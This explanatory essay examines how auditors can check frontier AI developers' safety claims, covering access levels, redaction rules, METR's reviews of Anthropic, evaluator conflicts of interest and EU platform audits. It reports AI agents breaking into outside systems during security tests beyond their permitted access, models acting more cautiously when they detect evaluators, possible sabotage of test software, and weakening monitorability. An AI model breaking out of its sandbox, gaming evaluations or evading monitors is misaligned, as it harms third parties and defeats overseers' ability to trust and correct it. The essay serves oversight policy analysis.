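Suppose a developer claims that its new model won't help anyone grow a dangerous virus. How well an auditor can check this claim depends on the auditor's access level, which is how much it may examine the developer's models and records and question the developer's staff.

| The auditor can | It can find out | It still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Use the public product | Whether the product refuses the requests the auditor tries | Whether the model or a separate filter is refusing |
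| Query the model with the filters off | What the model will do without them | How easily someone could retrain it to be more helpful |
| Work with the weights | How deep the refusals go, and whether this is the model on sale | What the developer knew, and when |
| Read internal records | Which tests the developer ran, and who approved the release | What nobody wrote down |
| Question staff | How people really made the decision | What they forget or are afraid to say |

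The difference between the model and its filter matters because a thief who copied the weights would leave the filter behind. An auditor with access to the weights can retrain the model slightly and see whether its refusals disappear. It can also compute a digital fingerprint of the model it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale. If the two differ, the developer gave the auditor a different model. The auditor can do all of this on the developer's computers, without its own copy of the model.

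A safe model may come from a careless company. The developer might have fixed a fault last week after ignoring warnings about it for six months, and an auditor could learn that only from its records and staff. Access to records also makes selective reporting harder. If a developer ran fifty tests and submitted only the best forty-five, an auditor who could search its test logs would probably notice. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole company by one part of it an "abstraction error", and they want auditors to examine a company's computers and management as well as its models.

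Auditors also need to be able to search for records the developer hasn't offered, because the developer may not know what it has. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) for such cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

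Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, before METR reported anything. Deep access can be useful even when the auditor finds nothing, because having to assemble evidence for an outsider can make a company look again.

### Four levels of assurance

A company can announce that an independent audit found no serious problems, whether the auditor spent a week testing a chatbot or a year in the company's offices. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

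| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly judges a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust, across all the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
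| AAL-4 | Can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The top level is so difficult because auditors can't rely on the developer's records alone. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, and its records explain what 90,000 of them did last month. The other 10,000 might have been idle or broken, or they might have been training a model the developer never mentioned. To rule that out, the auditor would need a way to check the chips themselves, because a company that hides a model can also falsify its records. Few people suspect today's developers of anything so elaborate, but a government that relied on an audit to enforce a limit on AI development would have to consider it.

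The levels would be most useful for exposing weak audits. A company could still hire an auditor for a quick look, but it would have to advertise the result as AAL-1. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would partly do the same without levels, by requiring compliance auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, and requiring IVOs to report any material limit on their access.

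Auditors also need ongoing access. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors can't do that with yearly visits, so they would need some continuous view of the developer's systems.

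### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

The simplest way to protect trade secrets is to keep the documents on the developer's premises. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer could require its compliance auditor to read sensitive material in a secure room there, and could forbid the auditor to copy documents, remove them or take notes. It could also impose a duty of confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, who would sign a stricter agreement than the others.

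These rules can also make an audit worse. An auditor who reads 2,000 pages without taking notes will miss contradictions between page 40 and page 1,900, and will have no proof if the developer later disputes what a document said. The bill gives IVOs more protection against such rules than it gives compliance auditors. A developer's restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so a general ban on notes would be hard to defend.

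A newer idea is to have an AI system read the secret files and give the auditor only a summary or the answer to a question. The auditor could ask whether a report left out any test results, without seeing the tests. But the auditor would have to trust the AI system, and shouldn't use the developer's own model without checking a sample of its answers by hand.

How much an auditor adds to the risk of a leak depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose 1,000 employees know it, and each has the same small chance of leaking it in a year. Six equally careful auditors would raise the expected number of leaks by

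6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6 percent.

If 1,000 employees know a secret, sharing it with six auditors would raise the expected number of leaks by only 6 percent, even if each auditor were ten times as likely to leak it as an employee. But if only 20 employees know the secret, six auditors who are as careful as the employees would raise the expected number of leaks by 30 percent. So it makes sense to let auditors freely see information that is widely known inside the company, and to reserve a secure room for secrets that the developer also guards from its own staff.

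Unlike an employee, an auditor with several clients holds the secrets of several competitors. The July FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to keep their unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years, so a break-in at one IVO could expose several developers' secrets. This is a realistic worry, since METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that neither group got any sensitive information, but it called the incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

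### What officials and the public may see

Illinois gives the auditor access to all necessary materials, subject to the developer's security and confidentiality rules, but state officials receive only a redacted report. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the developer makes the redactions it considers necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, before sending the report to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

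The developer must keep the unredacted original for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that. A prosecutor might be able to get it through a court, but would first need some reason to suspect that the redacted passages mattered. The developer has to describe and justify its redactions, but only as far as secrecy allows. In Illinois, an auditor could find a serious lapse, and the officials who enforce the law might never read about it.

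The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives federal officials more, especially for the largest developers.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see the unredacted report? | No state body has an explicit right | The Under Secretary of Commerce, though the clauses conflict | The Under Secretary and the US attorney general |
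| What justifies a redaction? | The developer's judgement that secrecy is necessary on listed grounds | Similar grounds, plus protecting methods of preventing risk | Similar grounds and personal privacy, but only as far as "reasonably necessary" |
| Can officials challenge a redaction? | No procedure in DLA Piper's summary | No procedure, though the Under Secretary may set standards | Yes, by asking the Under Secretary to review it |
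| Special exemption from freedom-of-information requests? | None in DLA Piper's summary | No | Yes |

The clauses on compliance audits are inconsistent. One lets the Under Secretary and the attorney general see the redacted report on request, although the developer has to publish it anyway. Another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If both clauses remained, the Under Secretary would have the full report, but the attorney general, who would have to take the developer to court, might have only the public version.

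For IVO assessments, both officials could ask for the full report and the evidence behind it. The IVO could put sensitive details in a confidential annex, which the published version would leave out. Either official, or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive reports, could ask for a review if they thought a developer had cut too much from the public version. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and could read the original in private first.

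This improves on Illinois, but the Under Secretary would decide every dispute, including those over reports that made the Under Secretary look bad. For example, an IVO might report that a developer's safety measures had been inadequate for a year and that the Under Secretary had known. Neither a journalist nor the IVO could start a review of the redactions in that report. A state attorney general could, but might have to guess at what was missing, because one clause lets participating states receive the IVO's reports while another requires the developer to send them a redacted copy.

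The exemption from the Freedom of Information Act would remove another way to obtain passages that a developer had redacted. The Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records and challenge a refusal in court. It already protects trade secrets, so the exemption would matter most for passages cut for weaker reasons. Customers, insurers and people harmed by a model would start from the redacted report.

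### METR's October review of Anthropic

An accurate report can still mislead readers by leaving things out. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's report was 186 pages long and raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

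Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its notice. Even if this was wrong, the report argued, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards had a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe.

METR published its findings in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or Anthropic's alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

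This is much less reassuring than a simple "low". If a model is safe because it is too weak to do much harm, that safety ends when the developer trains a stronger one, whereas good safeguards might last longer. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold these examples, since details of how a monitor failed could help someone evade it. But a member of the public who read all 186 pages carefully would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, and couldn't have found out why without the examples.

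The terms of the review were rather weak. METR worked only from the internal report and did not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could cut any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's comments, but did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But a veto could still mislead the public about audits in general. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and blocked the worst two, readers would see eight fairly good ones and wouldn't know the others existed. Developers are also most tempted to use a veto when the findings are worst. It would be better to give them a fixed period to correct factual errors and ask for specific redactions, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but no power to stop publication.

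### Six evaluators with employee-like access

Anthropic had already agreed to better terms by the time the review came out. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. Instead, outside evaluators would see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members have company computers, a place to work and access to almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis.

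Employee-like access gives auditors far more than outside evaluators had before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could at least compare them. Auditors with employee-like access can also look for documents that nobody thought to give them.

But evaluators who spend every day with a developer's staff may become too friendly with them, as government evaluators might. METR also depends on Anthropic's permission to be there, because no law yet requires this access. Anthropic sensibly says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they evaluate, but an evaluator with no shares can still fear losing its access, especially if no other developer has offered it access as good.

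In its next review of Anthropic, METR was more willing to disagree on a specific point. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research too much. METR had the private version of the report and a lot of other non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The October and November reviews covered different risks, so the comparison doesn't prove that deeper access caused the disagreement.

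The November review also showed how much careful wording can hide. Anthropic's public report said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

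Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would have been equally accurate for a figure of 1.3, and readers couldn't tell which was closer to the truth. An auditor can fix this by saying that the public wording is misleading, without publishing the secret number.

### Saying whether the missing parts matter

Legislators could also copy a disclosure rule from METR's reviews. For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing parts. METR had made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, saying that apart from the cases it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

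If an auditor states whether redactions change the impression a reader would get, readers can learn whether they are missing something important without learning the trade secret. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act instead rely on descriptions of the redactions in reports that the developer publishes. A developer can truthfully write "trade secret" beside a redacted paragraph that also contains the auditor's worst finding. A law that also required the auditor's statement would make it much harder to hide findings this way, and would add almost no burden.

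Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, wants developers to go further and publish the evidence itself. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing and verification because the science of losing control of AI is so immature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would undermine its developers. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass the test. She thinks people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements.

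Her argument is persuasive for test results and the reasoning behind a verdict. A reader of company accounts can trust the auditor without seeing every invoice, because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. AI auditors have no such agreement, so two honest ones could read the same private file and reach opposite conclusions. If both published only their verdicts, nobody else could work out which was right. Her argument is weaker for material that would help an attacker, and for training methods, which would mostly help the developer's competitors. Developers could meet much of her demand by publishing evidence by default and redacting only passages where they can name a specific harm.

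### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Auditors rely on employees to explain what the records mean and where else to look. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how risky this can be for employees.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and in late August METR published what its title called a "brief" investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. An outsider could not have done this by testing ChatGPT, because the agents had been running in OpenAI's own evaluation. A month before the report, METR had published a proposal on what outsiders should ask after such incidents and what access they might need.

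On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the reported reason was that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied misconduct in an October 8 open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

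OpenAI answered the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the three had shared or with whom.

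The researchers gave a very different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was the way he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to speak openly. It urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

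Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence that would settle the dispute is confidential. Both sides may be partly right. An employee can break a rule about sensitive information while trying to help an investigation, and a company can enforce that rule sincerely and still frighten everyone else who talks to investigators. Companies need such rules, because trade secrets would have little protection if each researcher could decide alone what to send outside.

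Whoever was right, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably answer an auditor's questions more cautiously, or ask a lawyer first. The auditor may never learn what the employee left out. Wider access to documents would help, but auditors would still need engineers who are willing to say that a test was badly designed.

A developer and its auditor could prevent many of these disputes by agreeing in advance what staff may discuss and who will settle doubtful cases within a day or two. The July FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to a developer's personnel, but its access clauses don't cover what happens to an employee who reveals too much. Whistleblower laws may not help, because an employee who explains to an auditor how a test works isn't necessarily reporting wrongdoing. These laws also vary by state. According to DLA Piper, Illinois copied California's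 whistleblower protections, while New York's RAISE Act has none. A law could protect employees who answer an official auditor's questions in good faith and still let a developer dismiss anyone who sends the same material to a rival.

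## Can auditors tell whether a frontier model is safe?

Nobody has a reliable way to measure how dangerous a frontier model is, so an auditor who is independent of the developer and reads every file can still reach the wrong verdict. Demands on auditors are growing anyway. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

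### A developer that passes one audit and fails the other

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a hacking test before every release. The developer will give the model 200 tasks, such as breaking into a practice server, and will delay the release if the model solves more than half. Its new model solves 86, or 43 percent, so the release goes ahead.

A compliance auditor reads the test logs, recalculates the score, and confirms that the developer ran the test before the release and that the right manager signed the decision. The developer then passes the audit. This work takes some technical skill, but the auditor can find all the answers in the records.

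An adequacy assessor looks at the same logs and sees that the model got one attempt at each task. A criminal could let it try 20 times. That makes no difference to tasks the model always solves or never solves. But if it solves a task one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent.

| Tasks | Chance of success per attempt | Expected solutions, one attempt | Expected solutions, 20 attempts |
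|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 percent | 80 | 80 |
| 60 | 10 percent | 6 | 53 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **200** | | **86 (43 percent)** | **133 (66 percent)** |

When given 20 attempts, the model goes well over the developer's own limit. The developer kept its promise but released a model that it would have held back after a better test.

Spotting the single attempt is the easy part. The assessor also has to judge whether half is the right limit, since a thief may need only one of the skills in the 43 percent. The assessor must then predict what the developer would do during a delay and whether any safeguard it added would stop a determined attacker. Competent assessors could disagree about all of these judgments.

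### What a clean result leaves open

Evaluations of frontier models mostly measure what a model could do for someone who misused it, how well the developer's safeguards would stop that person, or how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. Evidence that a model is dangerous is easier to trust than evidence that it is safe, because a tester who gets a model to write a working attack has shown that it can, while a failed attempt may mean that the model is incapable or that the tester prompted it badly.

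Rare behaviour is hard to find even with a good test. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who watches 3,000 tasks has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no sabotage. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will sabotage about 100 of them. The tester would have to watch about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing sabotage at least once, and would have to recognise it on sight.

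More testing doesn't solve the problem if a model behaves differently when tested. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, said that newer models don't reveal this and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

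The tests can also depend on the models being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that developers used the models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them. A model with bad intentions could use such a job to sabotage its own test. No one has caught those models doing this, but an auditor should ask which people and models worked on the test software.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's work when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling seems well suited to finding frequent, minor faults, but it is much less useful for biological weapons, where the first example in the sample could be a real attack.

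One round of tests is not enough in any case. Models change after a test, and even one that hasn't changed can answer the same request differently by plain chance, as Fathom notes in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*

Realistic tests can be dangerous too. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work in the autumn, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring tests as they run. These changes were necessary, but an agent with restricted access may look less capable than it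 would be if a criminal used it.

An auditor who can't predict everything a model will do can instead ask whether the developer would catch it misbehaving. Developers now often have another AI model watch an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and block harmful steps. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that this oversight is getting harder because many of the frontier-model properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Seven months earlier, in *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had drawn on 25 expert interviews to warn that oversight was likely to get harder without effective countermeasures.

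METR concluded in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because their capabilities were limited. If models become more capable while monitoring gets harder, an auditor using today's methods will have less basis for that conclusion.

### Too few auditors, many of them from the industry

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. This is probably too strict as a general rule, since an auditor can learn a good deal by questioning engineers, but even a much looser rule would be hard to meet. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, found that few outside organisations could assess frontier models and that their methods were still changing.

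Good tests are also getting more expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of development are making it harder for researchers to evaluate frontier models. In the hacking example, giving the model 20 attempts at each task costs up to 20 times as much as giving it one. An evaluator on a fixed budget has to run fewer tests or make each one less thorough.

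Laws that require audits could increase the supply of auditors. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would attract engineers to verification by making it a field of its own. Guaranteed customers would help, but a new firm can hire people faster than it can learn to judge catastrophic risk. If a law creates demand before reliable methods exist, it may mostly attract firms that are good at paperwork.

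California is trying to organise the profession early. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, the bill on verification organisations, into law. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that it sets standards for these organisations and that another new law creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. A registry will help developers find auditors, but it won't show whether an auditor's tests work.

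For now, much of the expertise comes from the developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the staff and funders of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Bak-Coleman found that many of these organisations employ former staff of AI companies. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman also found that much of the field is supported by money from the effective altruism movement, some of it from billionaires who also invest in AI companies, and asks how people would feel if an oil-funded charity paid for the inspectors of BP and Shell.

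Most people would trust inspectors less if they knew of their ties to developers. But the evidence shows only that these ties exist, not that any of them changed a verdict, and METR's criticism of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluators simply protect the industry. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would also exclude many of the people who know where a developer's tests are weak. It makes more sense to consider an evaluator's knowledge and conflicts of interest separately. A former engineer who hopes to return to the developer next year has a greater conflict than one who left four years ago and owns no shares, though both have useful knowledge.

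### AEF-1, an early standard for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is one of the first standards for this work. It prohibits the company being evaluated from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete a checklist, and readers can compare the answers.

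In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticizes the standard clause by clause. The checklist has a question about whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor, but none about people who left the developer last month, have just finished consulting for it, or are considering a job offer from it. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

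This gap has already appeared in real evaluations. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic while one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist's answer on simultaneous employment was, accurately, "No". METR deserves credit for mentioning the talks in the assessment's disclosures section, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have completed the same checklist without disclosing them. In another case, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI joined METR and worked on its report about several developers, including OpenAI. That report's checklist did not include his recent job.

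AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but if it still has a stake, it part-owns a company that is assessing its main rival. American heart specialists handle similar conflicts sensibly by letting an expert with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion about a treatment but not vote on the recommendation.

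The forum has since asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed by early October. The letter opposes any frontier developer owning or governing an embedded evaluator, or doing other significant business with it. It also calls on each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them say where they disagree. That last condition may be the most useful for judging adequacy because, as long as there is no agreed method, a reader learns more from two assessors who disagree and explain why than from one confident verdict.

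A checklist of this kind protects readers from a biased evaluator but not from an honest one with a poor test. Governments have begun to work on the tests. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU, issued its first guidance on good practice for third-party evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* goes further, proposing a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Unlike a voluntary checklist, an accreditor could refuse someone with a pending job offer, but it would still need a way to tell good tests from bad ones.

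### The EU's yearly audits of large platforms

No law has yet led to an audit of a frontier developer's safety framework. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which has led to yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines in the EU since 2024. Compliance with many of the Act's duties is a question of fact, such as whether a platform explains its moderation decisions to users. The Act also requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to society, and auditing that duty takes the same kind of judgement as auditing a frontier developer's safety framework.

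Nineteen services published their first audit reports by late November 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that Big Four accounting firms had written most of them. An auditor can approve a company, approve it with stated exceptions (a qualified opinion), find that it doesn't comply (an adverse opinion), or decline to give an opinion (a disclaimer). According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, by authors from the accounting firm KPMG, 18 of the 19 services received an adverse or qualified opinion.

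That result is surprisingly tough, and it shows that auditors will report failures on factual duties even when the platforms they audit hire and pay them. But a qualified opinion can rest on one small failing, so the figure doesn't mean that 18 platforms were seriously breaking the law.

The auditors were much less willing to commit themselves on the disputed questions. KPMG compared the first reports and counted two services for which the auditor declined to give any overall opinion. KPMG's counts of eighteen and two must overlap, because they add up to more than 19. The European Commission had open investigations into seven services, and for each of them the auditor declined to give an opinion on several individual duties. These were the duties on which the public most needed an independent view, although an auditor may reasonably not want to guess what the Commission will decide.

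At least one auditor, FTI Consulting, was bolder. Its audit of X reached unfavourable conclusions on some duties that the Commission was investigating at the time. X then replaced FTI with BDO, as DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) recounts. X may have had other reasons for the change, but every other auditor could see that it had replaced an unusually critical one.

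Holznagel describes five structural shortcomings in the first reports, including parts of the law that auditors left out without a legitimate reason. Auditors also seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in any depth, especially risks from the systems that choose what users see. KPMG's comparison supports this, as the risk sections ranged from very short to very long and had no consistent way of reporting. A few reports also disclosed that the platforms had set their own benchmarks for compliance, much as a frontier developer writes its own safety framework.

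Even factual claims were hard to verify. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined how the auditors of all 19 services had checked the data in the platforms' transparency reports, and found significant problems across different platforms. An auditor checking a chatbot company's claim about how many dangerous requests it blocked last year would face the same difficulty, because they would have to find the requests the company failed to count.

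The second round of audits, in November 2025, covered 23 services. Content moderation drew more negative opinions than any other subject, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Auditors had therefore not become uniformly more lenient, although two years is a short time to judge by.

The European Commission's view of these audits is less clear. In the regulation that sets the rules for them, it calls them "an important tool" for supervising platforms, but DSA Observatory questions how seriously the Commission takes them in practice. The €120 million fine against X is weak evidence either way. The Commission was already investigating X before the first audit appeared, so the audit can't have started the case, though it may have supplied some of the evidence. A case that began with an auditor's finding would be better evidence.

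The platform audits suggest that auditors of AI developers will judge compliance reasonably well but avoid committing themselves on adequacy, where their judgement matters most. AI assessors may do better because a law can require them to give an opinion on adequacy, as the July FRONTIER Act would require of IVOs, and because they can be specialists instead of accountants. But a legal requirement to give an opinion wouldn't ensure that it is well founded.

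### When is an imperfect audit worth having?

The Center for Democracy & Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of assessments could miss the most important sources of risk, ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

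An audit based on the single-attempt hacking test would miss the danger from repeated attempts and every risk other than hacking. After a disaster, the developer could still cite the auditor's approval as proof that it had been careful. If a legislature protected audited developers from lawsuits, as California's SB 813 originally proposed, a weak audit could leave victims worse off than no audit.

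Defenders of early audits can reply that even a weak audit leaves a record that outsiders can use to compare companies. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* uses the platform audits this way, comparing how social media services let influencers label paid posts. The auditors only checked each company against one clause of the law, but an outsider could read their reports together and see which platforms had done more than others. Comparing audits of five frontier developers could similarly show that four give a model 20 attempts at each hacking task and the fifth gives it one.

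An audit can also deter developers from lying. If a developer tells its auditor in March that it has tested a model for dangerous biological capabilities, the auditor may ask for the logs. If the model contributes to an attack in June, investigators can compare that specific, dated statement with what the company did. The company's lawyers know this and will want to remove any claim that the engineers can't support.

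This benefit is limited. The developer with the 43 percent score made a true claim but ran a bad test, and fear of being caught lying would not have improved the test. Publishing the method would have helped more, because any security expert who read that the model had only one attempt per task could have pointed out the flaw before the release, even if the profession had not yet agreed on what an adequate test is.

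## Who checks the regulator and the auditors?

If an auditor publishes its methods, outside experts can spot a bad test, but it usually takes a government official to act on what they find. An official who wants to please a developer can ignore a harsh report, license a lenient verifier, or never repeat an auditor's work to check it.

Economists have worked out how often an outsider must check such an official to keep them honest. New York State has tried something similar by auditing the city agency that enforces a law on hiring software.

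### The price of an official's silence

In the basic model, published by the economist Jean Tirole in 1986, an employer hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the worker could do better, and can report it or hide it, but can't forge it. The worker is willing to pay the supervisor to hide it, so Tirole's remedy is for the employer to pay the supervisor at least as much to report it.

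In 1991 Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied this idea to regulation, with Congress as the employer, an agency as the supervisor and a regulated company as the worker. Favours such as future jobs may be worth less to the official than they cost the company. Laffont and Tirole concluded that Congress can reward the agency for revealing what it knows, and can also change the rules so that the company gains less from keeping a fact hidden.

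Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée added an external auditor in 1993. In their version, shareholders rely on an internal auditor who may side with the manager. The external auditor won't, but costs more, so the shareholders may send one only some of the time. The internal auditor can't tell when, and so has a reason to be honest every time.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how often the outsider has to come. A developer breaks a rule and saves 100 if the official who noticed says nothing. The official values each unit of favour at 0.6, so the most the developer can offer is worth 60 to the official. An outsider re-checks the case with probability *q*. If the outsider finds the violation, the official loses the favour and also pays a penalty *P*, perhaps a lost job. On average, silence earns the official

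(1 − *q*) × 60 − *q* × *P*,

which is positive only while *q* is below 60 ÷ (60 + *P*).

| Penalty for a caught official | Share of cases the outsider must re-check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent |
| 60 | 50 percent |
| 140 | 30 percent |
| 540 | 10 percent |

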